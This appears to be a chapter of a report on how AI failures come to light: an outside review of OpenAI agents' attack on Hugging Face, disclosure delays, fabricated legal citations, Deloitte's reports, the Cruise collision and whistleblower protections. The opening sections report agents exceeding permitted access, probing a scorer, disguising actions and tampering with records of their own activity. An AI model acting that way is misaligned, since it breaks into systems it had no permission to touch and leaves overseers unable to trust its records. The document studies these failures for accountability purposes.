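OpenAI let a few outsiders see much more after the Hugging Face attack. It brought in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They agreed on terms on 29 July and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

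OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the material.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state whether they thought the cuts mattered. They wrote that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response.

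OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and nine of its researchers spoke with them at some length. This access let the investigators work out that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which they could not have learned from any website's logs. The investigators also published details that embarrassed OpenAI, such as the agents' attempts to tamper with records of their own actions.

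The range of questions was much narrower. The terms excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how far the intrusion had gone and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also excluded a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The agents on the German wiki had nearly stopped posting on 22 June, four days before the chosen period began, so volunteers without access could answer a question that was outside the invited investigators' terms.

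Critics focused on OpenAI's control of the review's terms. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access, so they have to consider how hard to push. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was worried about the review's limited scope. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to an air crash investigation in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs.

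Wildeford is right about the time, but the evidence was better preserved than he suggests. Wijk and colleagues estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. On their first two visits, they relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. They reached the higher coverage only because they returned a third time and received a larger set. Krueger's objection is harder to answer, because a report softened to protect future access would look much like one whose investigators found less to criticise.

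Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, and those agents made mistakes that took a while to notice. The analysis agents ran on one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found no case of that model lying to them, but they could not rule it out. At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. All of the disguises the investigators found were small experiments, but they might have missed subtler ones.

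Investigators could have this depth of access without the company choosing the dates and questions. If a regulator had appointed the same three people and let them follow the evidence back from 26 June, they might have found the wiki before Von Arx did.

### Counting the runs where nothing happened

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published incidents from its own testing. Potter's *The OpenAI agents didn't go rogue. They went out of scope, together* lists it as one of four organisations, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, that have disclosed agents reaching systems they had no permission to touch. In the institute's tests, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 4% and 15%. Because the institute published the total number of runs, anyone can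 compare this rate with a later model's on the same test.

A similar rate can't be calculated for the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI started "tens of thousands" of agents, which is too vague to use as a denominator. The agents also influenced one another, so the attack was closer to a single incident than to 700 independent failures. Of the 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

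The institute's rate applies only to the tasks it chose, and a hospital or a bank might see a very different rate. The institute may also have found disclosure easier than a company would, because it has no AI product to sell. Even when companies volunteer an account, their first version tends to be incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both later said that their agents had done more than the companies first thought, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

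### Who spoke first

The delays in this table run from the first known activity to the first public account. The table omits the institute's test runs because they were not a single event with a clear start.

| Incident | First known activity | Who made it public | When | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9 July | Hugging Face, without knowing the source | 16 July | 7 days |
| OpenAI's role in that attack | 9 July | OpenAI | 21 July | 12 days |
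| Message boards inside OpenAI | 12 May | OpenAI, at a security conference | August | About 3 months |
| German wiki | 24 May | Von Arx's group and Reuters | 4 September | 103 days |
| More than 10 other sites | May to July | Volunteers, CivAI and others | By 9 September | About 2 to 4 months |
| University of New Mexico | 25 May | Transluce | 23 September | 121 days |
| Data USA | 28 May | Transluce | 23 September | 118 days |
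| Australian health institute | 20 June | Transluce and the Australian prime minister | 23 September | 95 days |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | Transluce | Late September | About 100 days |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May | Transluce | 30 September | 125 days |

Hugging Face was fast because it noticed a serious break-in to its own systems and had to deal with it. Most of the other affected parties saw nothing or saw something that looked like a nuisance. Reuters contacted the owners of several of the small sites, and none of them replied.

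The delays were long mostly because people started looking late. Von Arx's group began finding posts in late August, and nearly all the other findings followed within five weeks. Wiedermann-Möller needed a few hours to find new sites, and Asymmetric Security needed a weekend. The records had been public all along, so if somebody had checked them routinely in June, when the agents were posting most heavily, Hugging Face might have had a warning before the attack in July.

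Routine checking would cost little compared with an air-monitoring network, but someone has to pay for it and decide what to look for. Public archives and scanning services could help by keeping their logs longer and letting researchers search them. They would have to protect ordinary users, whose visits are in the same logs. Von Arx's group removed personal details and human traffic before releasing its data, which is a sensible minimum.

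### Beyond the public web

A search like this works only where a website keeps a public record. Some of the sites the agents used had permanently deleted their pages. Even a complete record contains only what the agents wrote or requested, so Von Arx's group had to guess at the agents' instructions and could not tell whether OpenAI had been training or testing them.

If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both stayed silent, the volunteers would probably have missed the most serious incident, the Hugging Face attack. The evidence was on Hugging Face's servers and in OpenAI's logs, so the public records that revealed the wiki agents would have been of little use. Only OpenAI could have disclosed the break-in to its own systems, because it was the developer, the deployer and the affected party. A cloud provider such as Microsoft may hold some evidence of what its customers' agents do, but it has little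 commercial reason to look for it and even less to publish what it finds.

The agents that people found were unusually easy to spot. They reused distinctive phrases, and many used names that included "OpenAI". Agents without these habits could have used the same sites and gone unnoticed. If developers now stop their agents from writing on public websites, other people's sites will be safer, but some of the evidence will disappear. Fewer discoveries next year could mean that agents are behaving better or that they are misbehaving where outsiders can't see.

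Many AI failures leave no trace on public websites. The triage software's mistake appears only in the hospital's records and perhaps the developer's, so volunteers could not discover it by searching the web.

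## Using people who gain from exposing AI failures

The volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents started late and might never have started. A more dependable searcher is someone who can see the evidence, gains from exposing the failure, and is not one of the parties that prefer silence. This approach needs no new institution, because courts, markets and universities already have many rivals and critics. The gain may be money, a won case, new customers or professional pride. It can also be illegitimate, since criminals sometimes publish their victims' breaches to make them pay.

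### Invented citations in court filings

American lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, and AI chatbots sometimes make these decisions up. A lawyer who files an invented citation hopes nobody will notice, and neither the client nor the chatbot's developer gains from publicity. But the filing also goes to a judge, who has to rule on it, and to an opposing lawyer, who can help their own case by exposing the invented citation.

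The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, which Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, summarises in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The passenger's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. On 22 June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge imposed the fine largely because they had defended the fakes when challenged, so concealment cost them more than a prompt admission would have.

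Charlotin's database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It held 712 cases in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026. The fourth quarter had 117 cases with more than five weeks left, a pace that would give about 200.

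Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the fall. But in *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that invented citations rose from 1.23% with a mid-2024 model to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Models have improved since then, so Charlotin may well be right. Still, the count also depends on what people can detect. If chatbots now misdescribe real decisions instead of inventing them, the errors are harder to spot and fewer will reach the database. The database also misses any fake that an opponent noticed and quietly used to bargain for a better settlement.

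Opposing lawyers can profit from exposing fake citations. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that found theirs. But checking is often a poor investment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that many citations support minor points nobody disputes, and that a lawyer who finds an error must spend more of the client's money making sure it isn't a typo. Suppose, for illustration, that a proper check costs $600 and one brief in 100 contains an invented case. A lawyer who checks every brief then spends an average of $60,000 for each fake found, slightly more than the Illinois award. If the lawyer checks only briefs that look odd, and one in ten of those contains a fake, the cost falls to $6,000. The financial incentive to check therefore weakens as fakes become rarer.

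Some courts have started to penalise lawyers who don't check their opponents' citations. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, according to the law library of the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The court fined the lawyer responsible $10,000 but refused to award legal fees to the other side, which had not noticed the fabrications. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dispute over custody of a pet dog in which one lawyer cited two fake decisions, the other copied them into a draft order, and the trial court adopted the order. When the second lawyer's client appealed because the decisions were fake, the appeals court held in March 2026 that he had forfeited the argument.

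Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, warns that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope." Withholding a reward, as in *Noland*, is milder than a fine and still gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' filings.

When opposing lawyers miss fabricated law in a brief, judges may still catch it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes two appeals from mid-2026 in which the court itself found the fabrications. Opposing lawyers check the parts of a brief that threaten their client, and the error may be elsewhere. In one of the appeals, a lawyer for New York City explained that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the city.

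Checking citations also requires access to court decisions. Many American decisions are easy to find only in expensive commercial databases, so someone who relies on free ones may mistake a real case for a fake. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 genuine citations that did not turn up in CourtListener, a free database. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, wrongly flagged 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage since 2001, which makes checking cheaper and false accusations less likely.

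Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms may make more of these errors because they have less time and support. Large firms may also be better at catching the errors or quietly correcting them before a judge records them, and the database is not enough to separate the two explanations.

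Scientific papers are as open to inspection as court filings, but their readers seldom have an opponent's motive to check the references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were invented. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

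In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department put the report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to an unfamiliar book with a preposterous title. It was either "hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret," Rudge said in a story Newsday carried. The report also cited academic papers that did not exist and contained a made-up quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

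Rudge alerted journalists, and one of them wrote to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. A deputy secretary passed the questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day, according to an email the department has since released. Fortune (2025) reported that a revised version of the report quietly replaced the original on 3 October. The new version acknowledged that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The firm apologised in a letter dated 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). It refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the original price.

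The department was the affected party, but it had also accepted and published the report, which was in effect an audit of its own legal compliance. If its staff had found the errors first, they would have had some reason to ask for a quiet correction. Rudge had no such reason, and he gained no money from exposing the errors. He objected to seeing colleagues' work used as "tokens of legitimacy", and thought it more serious that the report misstated the law to a government that relied on it. His expertise mattered as much as his independence, because most readers would not have questioned the title of an unfamiliar book.

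A similar case in Canada shows how a supplier and its customer can work together when a failure is exposed. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, Deloitte cited fake studies under the names of real researchers in a health report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Independent, a local news outlet, investigated, and internal emails later showed that Deloitte had helped the government draft its response to the investigation. A watchdog said it had no power to look into the firm's use of AI (Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*).

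In October 2026 the state of Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund over another AI-aided report, this one about universities, which contained fake references and wrong sums, according to *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026). A contract that promised a fixed refund for every false reference would give customers a standing reason to check, though it wouldn't oblige them to publish what they found.

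Some of those who find AI failures have a commercial motive to expose them. In June 2026, a report on AI by the accounting firm KPMG turned out to contain hallucinations, and the coverage included a warning from GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, about invented citations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*). Such a company can gain customers when these failures become public, but it also gains from exaggerating the problem, so its findings are most useful when readers can look up the references themselves.

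### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had built the taxi's driving system and was operating the car. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

When Cruise met regulators the next day, more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The firm said Cruise's staff tried to play the full video in several meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the federal road safety agency and its early statements to journalists, which emphasised the human driver's fault.

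California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed the cars, said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full recording and received it on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video on 3 October. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits and publicly explained why.

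Cruise later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. It also settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The fines were small for a company its size, and losing its permits did far more damage.

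The Cruise case fits this mechanism less well than a court case does, because nobody at the department made money from exposing the company. But the department had a public duty, the power to withdraw a permit and a source that did not depend on Cruise. Two agencies dealing with Cruise could compare what each had seen, and an omission in one meeting became visible to someone who had attended another.

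In all three cases, an outsider who owed nothing to the parties who preferred silence could examine what the AI system had produced or done. The opposing lawyer had a different client, Rudge had no contract with Deloitte or the department, and the licensing officials didn't work for Cruise. Inspection was easier in some cases than in others. Anyone with a good database can look up a citation, but Cruise owned the footage, and officials had to know enough to ask for the rest of it. In the Arup fraud, nobody outside the firm and the gang saw the video call.

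### What companies do once a failure is known

Exposing an incident does not make a company explain it. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents and examined the 48 that had at least one news report tagged as a response. There were 163 such reports. Only five of those reports were official statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledged the incident. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages, and a security company published another after its patrol robot ran into a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't say what they had learned or would do differently.

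The other reports mostly recorded the reactions of victims, lawmakers and other outsiders, or answers that companies gave when a journalist or regulator asked. The companies often blamed somebody else. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, blamed an outside supplier. When a hospital algorithm predicted sepsis less accurately than advertised, its developer said that customers had been able to adjust it.

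Cases where a single company both built and ran the system make up 45% of all the incidents but only 33% of those with a response, even though the company has nobody else to blame. Richards and colleagues also suggest that developers respond more to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay offended the public, but after harming an organisation, it opened an official inquiry within a month. These patterns are only suggestive, because the Microsoft example compares just two incidents and the database's reliance on news skews the whole sample.

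Deloitte answered a customer that could demand a refund, Cruise answered a regulator that could take its cars off the road, and lawyers answer to judges. A finder who can only embarrass a company should expect a short statement, but to get an explanation, the finder needs to reach somebody with power over the company.

### Opening private work to inspection

Outsiders never see the output of most AI uses. A manager may act on an AI-written forecast that never leaves the company, and a job applicant whom a model ranks last sees only a rejection. The applicant would gain from exposing an error and has no obligation to the employer, but lacks the information needed to find one. Employers could give rejected applicants their scores, the information behind them and the name of the software, and groups of applicants could then compare their results.

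Work that public bodies buy is easier to open to outside scrutiny. A government could publish every AI-assisted report it commissions, noting where the supplier used AI and linking to each source. A specialist like Rudge could then check the references in an afternoon. Officials who dislike the scrutiny might commission private briefings instead, so the publication rule should cover any paid advice that supports a public decision, with narrow exceptions for secrets.

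In the emergency department, the patient's lawyer, the hospital's insurer and a rival software supplier could all gain from finding a failure in the triage software. They would need a log of the information the software received, its version, the rank it gave and any change a nurse made. The hospital could be required to give this log to injured patients or their families on request, without a lawsuit. But few patients would ask unless they knew that software had ranked them, so the hospital would have to tell them first. A rival supplier should see only records without names. Because the supplier would profit even from a false alarm, an independent doctor should confirm its findings before anyone acts on them.

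Failures in private chatbot conversations are harder to expose, because often only the user and the developer can read them, and a user whom the chatbot has misled may not realise it. Developers could let users download a digitally signed transcript that records the date and model version, so that a user, or a relative after the user's death, could prove it was genuine. Researchers could also invite people to donate conversations. Donors would probably leave out the most embarrassing ones, but publishing every conversation would violate the privacy of far more people than it would protect.

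Someone who looks for failures to profit from them can also sell their silence. A rival supplier might drop its complaint in return for a share of the contract, and a patient's lawyer might accept a confidential settlement. Courts avoid part of this problem when they award fees only to lawyers who tell the judge about a fake citation. A reward for finding triage failures could likewise be paid only after the finder gives the evidence to the health regulator.

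## Protecting and rewarding insiders who report

Outsiders can expose only the failures they have evidence for, and developers or deployers keep the logs of most AI systems. Their employees can already see these logs, and even if each employee has only a small chance of speaking up in a given year, the chance that at least one does grows with the number of employees and years. The designers of a reporting channel must decide whom it protects, what insiders may report and to whom, how to keep their names secret, whether to pay them, and how to deal with employers who punish them. An English hospital had settled none of these questions when one of its doctors noticed that too many babies were dying.

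### Stephen Bolsin and the Bristol babies

Stephen Bolsin became a consultant anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in 1988. He noticed that heart operations on babies took much longer than at the London hospital where he had worked, and that more of the babies died. In 1990 he wrote about the death rate to John Roylance, who ran the hospital. By Bolsin's account, he was then rebuked by James Wisheart, the senior heart surgeon, who later became the hospital's medical director as well.

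Bolsin then started collecting figures. He and a colleague, Andrew Black, found that death rates for several operations were well above the national average. Bolsin raised his concerns with senior doctors in Bristol and eventually with an official at the Department of Health. The magazine *Private Eye* wrote about the unit in 1992, but the operations continued.

On 11 January 1995, doctors met to decide whether the surgeon Janardan Dhasmana should operate on 18-month-old Joshua Loveday the next day. Only Bolsin opposed the operation. Joshua died on the operating table, and nobody had told his parents about the meeting.

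In 1998 the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, struck off Wisheart and Roylance and barred Dhasmana from operating on children for three years. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy estimated in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit.

By then Bolsin had left Britain. He said colleagues had shut him out and he could not find a comparable post there, so in 1996 he moved to a hospital in Geelong, Australia. The Royal College of Anaesthetists gave him a medal in 2013, 23 years after his letter to Roylance.

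Bolsin was an expert who had seen the operations and had figures to back him up. But everyone he could tell either lacked the power to stop the operations or had a stake in the unit's reputation. Wisheart was one of the surgeons whose results were in question, and as medical director he was also the manager a worried doctor would normally approach. This was one-sided concealment, because the parents would certainly have wanted to know, but they didn't know enough to ask.

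### Who exposes corporate fraud

Bolsin's case is famous, so it may not be typical. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each one to light. Their answers sometimes differed from the popular story. Sherron Watkins became known as the Enron whistleblower, but they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

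Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (7%). The true share may be higher, because employees may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors who got the credit. Dyck and colleagues point out that employees learn about fraud through their normal work, while outside investigators have to go looking for it.

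In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that after they spoke out, the company fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities. Congress had passed a law in 2002 to protect such employees, but the study found no sign that it had any effect. The sample ends only two years later, so this is weak evidence against legal protection in general. Still, a law that lets people sue after losing their jobs doesn't help much if no other firm in the industry will hire them.

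### Whether to pay

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. These rewards are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. In a study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for some other differences between industries, although healthcare workers may also feel a stronger duty to speak up. The employees who won cases under the Act received an average of $46.7 million. In an earlier version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that these rewards had not led to more frivolous lawsuits.

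Rewards may also prevent some frauds. Heemin Lee of Baruch College in New York studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act and found that such laws can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

The SEC has its own programme for breaches of securities law. A whistleblower who voluntarily provides original information can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected if the case produces more than $1 million in penalties. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the money comes from a fund that lawbreakers pay into. The figures for 2024 are from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and those for 2026 are from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

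| Year to 30 September | Awards | Total awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

The totals can vary a lot because a few large cases may make up most of a year's total. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has also become stingier.

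A large average award doesn't make reporting financially worthwhile for most insiders. Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the triage software expects a 60% chance of retaliation, which would cost $500,000 in lost earnings. The expected loss is $300,000. If the regulator would fine the company $20 million and pay the engineer 20%, the reward would be $4 million. The engineer could then expect to gain financially only if the chance of receiving the reward is above 7.5%.

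The average tip to the SEC has much worse odds. The agency received about 27,000 tips in 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It gave awards to 48 people that year, or about one for every 300 of the remaining tips. This ratio is rough because many awards relate to tips from earlier years. An engineer with internal documents would have far better odds than someone with a hunch, so rewards mainly attract the people a regulator most wants to hear from. Rewards would do less for someone like Bolsin in 1990, who had a well-founded suspicion but had not yet collected the figures.

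A reward tied to fines also works only if someone has broken a law that carries a large fine. California's law on the most advanced AI models limits fines to $1 million per violation. If the state paid whistleblowers 30%, the largest reward for a single violation would be $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. If the danger reported involved no violation, there would be no fine to share. A reward programme for AI would need larger fines, or a separate fund that pays according to the value of the information.

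### Lessons from 30 whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers' motives and what happened to them afterwards. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Some results are ranges because the sources did not always contain the information needed.

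At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while 27% had a financial one and at least a third seemed to hold a grudge. Only four of them used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that money is unimportant. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Speaking out harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped the careers of 17% to 30%.

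Half of them first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Bolsin also reported internally before going outside. Because people who go outside have often tried reporting internally first, a company that takes internal reports seriously could settle many of these cases early.

The sample contains only people who succeeded in getting attention. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by also considering colleagues who knew about the wrongdoing but stayed silent. The bias could push the retaliation figure up, because a dramatic firing makes a case more newsworthy, or down, because the sample omits cases where an employer frightened someone into silence. Even without bias, a sample of 30 is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

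The finding that only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity is probably the least reliable, because people who stay anonymous rarely become famous. Among the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues studied, 45% did not identify themselves individually.

### Protecting the whistleblower's identity

An employer can't easily punish someone it can't identify, so anonymity may protect an insider better than the right to sue. Beri and Baker recommend letting people report through a lawyer or an anonymous website. The website should let investigators send questions back, because an anonymous report that leaves out a crucial date may be useless if they can't ask for it.

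Removing a whistleblower's name often isn't enough to hide their identity. If only five engineers knew about the fault in the triage software, the developer can guess from the details who reported it. A regulator can make this harder by inspecting some companies at random every year, so that an inspection after a tip looks like any other. It can also ask for a broad set of records instead of just the document the whistleblower mentioned.

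Anonymity has a drawback for the whistleblower too. It's hard for someone to argue that they were fired for reporting if their employer didn't seem to know about the report. Insiders could leave a sealed record of their identity with the regulator when they report, and open it later if they need to prove retaliation.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. It went further than an ordinary nondisclosure agreement because it covered even criticism based entirely on public information. Employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million.

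OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the relevant powers. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and within days it released most former employees from the promise. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and the secrecy clause made it hard for outsiders to learn why.

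On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

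They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried them broke no law. In October 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the New York City Council that leading companies did not know how to keep AI systems from pursuing goals their developers had not given them, according to the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Not knowing how to do this isn't generally a crime, so a channel that accepts only reports of lawbreaking would not accept such a warning.

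### Whom the new laws protect

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state that whistleblower protection was one of the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes such protection. In the EU, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many European laws, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. Its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

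| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of developers of the most advanced models, if their job involves managing severe safety risks | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, and specific dangers of catastrophe even if lawful | Breaches of the AI Act | Lawbreaking, serious dangers to the public, and security lapses |
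| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and internal investigators | The employer or an authority, and the public under some conditions | Federal authorities, Congress and managers |
| Money for reporting | None | None | None |
| Remedy for retaliation | Lawsuit, court orders and legal fees | Employer must prove it had another reason | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

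California's SB 53 covers reports of some lawful dangers but protects few people. Its definition of a catastrophe requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It would not protect a nurse who reports that triage software sent a bleeding patient to the back of the queue, because the hospital didn't build an advanced model and one death is below the threshold. The nurse would have to rely on older patient safety laws. The EU protects many more people, including contractors, but only when they report lawbreaking. The federal bill is broad in both whom it protects and what they can report. None of the three offers a reward.

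The rules on proof may matter more than the size of the damages, because the employer holds most of the evidence about why it fired someone. In California, the employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

Large developers in California must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the whistleblower every month. The EU requires most employers with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel, but people may report directly to the authorities instead. That option would have helped Bolsin, whose internal channel led to a surgeon he was worried about.

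### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. All three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

Korbak had been in contact with METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired them for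 putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang's case seems different. She says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of a technical error by OpenAI, and reported it within minutes. Her account appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by Koch and two other advocates. They also point out that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to working with independent evaluators.

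OpenAI defended the decision on 9 October. It cited a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News, but it gave no specific reasons. A company has to be able to fire people, including safety researchers, who leak secrets, but it could also use a rule about confidential information to get rid of critics. Outsiders can't tell which happened here, though an independent person who could read the messages in confidence might be able to.

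Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, the new protections in California's SB 53 may not help them much. The law lists who may receive a protected report, and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. Evaluators depend on frank conversations with employees. The three researchers fear that the company's handling of their dismissals has discouraged others from speaking freely, which could happen whatever the real reason for the dismissals. Lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list and protect evaluators' own staff when they take a concern to a regulator.

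### Objections to whistleblower channels

Critics worry that a channel will attract false or trivial reports, especially if it pays. Such reports do burden the SEC, which barred five people from its programme in 2025 for repeatedly making frivolous claims for awards, and two people sent nearly half of all tips. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If companies expect fines whether or not they obey the law, they have less reason to obey it. A programme therefore needs enough staff to check its tips, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is far too small.

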